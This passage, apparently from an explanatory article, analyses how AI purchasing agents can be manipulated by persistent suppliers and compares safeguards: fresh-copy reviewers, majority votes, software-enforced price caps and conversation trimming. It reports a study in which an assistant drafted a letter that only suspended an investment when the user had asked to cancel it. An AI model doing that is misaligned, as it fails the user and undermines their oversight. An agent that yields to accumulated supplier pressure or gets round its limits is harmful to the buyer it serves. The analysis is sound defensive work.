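The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review in the old session could be due to chance. Song left out one run of the single review because its records couldn't be verified, and including it would have made that lead statistically significant. The fresh session also missed almost three quarters of the errors. A fresh copy might do better or worse at approving a price, which is a different task from finding a bug.

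The statement of facts is a weak point because an agent that writes it after forty friendly messages may describe the deal in the supplier's terms. Ordinary software should therefore fill in the price, quantity, delivery date and rival quotes. A summary can also change a model's estimate of whether it has enough information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), models guessed answers about equally well from a full conversation and from a summary of its clues. But on one guessing game, Qwen2.5 7B's estimate of the chance that it had enough information fell from 63% to 13% when it read the summary instead of the full conversation. An approver with the same tendency might reject good deals because it rates its information as insufficient.

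A persistent supplier can also simply try again. In the earlier example, a fresh copy that knew about the supplier's reliable deliveries accepted $120 30% of the time. If the agent submits the same deal five times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Requiring a majority of 21 fresh copies to approve the deal would lower the chance of approval to about 3% per attempt and 13% over five attempts. Refusing to reconsider an unchanged deal would take less compute.

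Requiring human approval doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Yang's experiment with 360 people, one group asked an assistant to cancel an investment, but the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three quarters of the group sent the letter, including 11 people who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

### Limits outside the model

A price limit that ordinary software enforces works the same way at message forty as at message one. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a purchasing system with such a limit. A planning program sets how many sellers to approach and the most each negotiating agent may pay. Other software checks every action an agent proposes before carrying it out, so the language model can't authorise a payment on its own.

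The system also gives the buyer an alternative to raising its price. If each seller accepts the capped price with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $m$ sellers accepts is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.4$, negotiating with one seller gives a 40% chance of a deal, and negotiating with four raises it to 87%. The planner weighs this increase against the cost of each extra negotiation.

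The cap is only as reliable as the data used to set it. Sellers who expect the planner to learn from past deals could refuse low offers for a while to raise its estimates. Secure payments don't solve this. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay with signed authorisations. The signatures protect transaction details after signing, but not the messages and tool results that led the agent to agree. A valid signature on a $97 deal therefore doesn't show that the part was worth $97 to the buyer.

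### Trimming the history

If the conversation history causes the problem, the owner could remove some of that history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* on real chats with four models, including GPT-5.2. They used another model to compare replies written with the full conversation to replies written with shortened versions.

| What the model kept | Quality compared with the full conversation |
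|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of its own replies | Often as good or better |
| Only the most recent exchange | Often as good |
| User messages only | Slightly worse |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

The first two versions used about an eighth of the context. Trimming worked partly because 36.4% of the user messages made sense on their own. Trimming also removed old mistakes. In one case, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for code using another. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code when it could see its earlier reply, but got the code right when that reply was removed.

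These were chats with a user who wanted help, whereas in a negotiation the messages in the user's position come from the supplier. Keeping the user's messages and dropping the model's replies would preserve all forty of the supplier's friendly messages and delete the agent's refusals. Those refusals may have been helping the agent hold firm, since models change their answers more often when they can't see their earlier ones. Keeping only the latest exchange removes most of the supplier's influence, but also any rival quote or price limit that appears earlier in the conversation.

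Rules need to be stored separately because summaries often drop them. In tests of compaction, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of users' side instructions on average, and a method that kept just the last five turns lost nearly all of them. When a separate program extracted the instructions and added them back after each summary, more than 90% were kept. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent also needs a lasting record of its trades, because without one a trader could repeat a profitable cycle each time the context is trimmed.

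Trimming also makes an agent behave more like a fresh copy, because it leaves the agent with almost no history. This makes the owner's one-shot tests more accurate, but also the supplier's map. Trimming protects against influence that builds up over a conversation, but not against a weakness the model has at the first message, which becomes easier for a supplier to find in advance.
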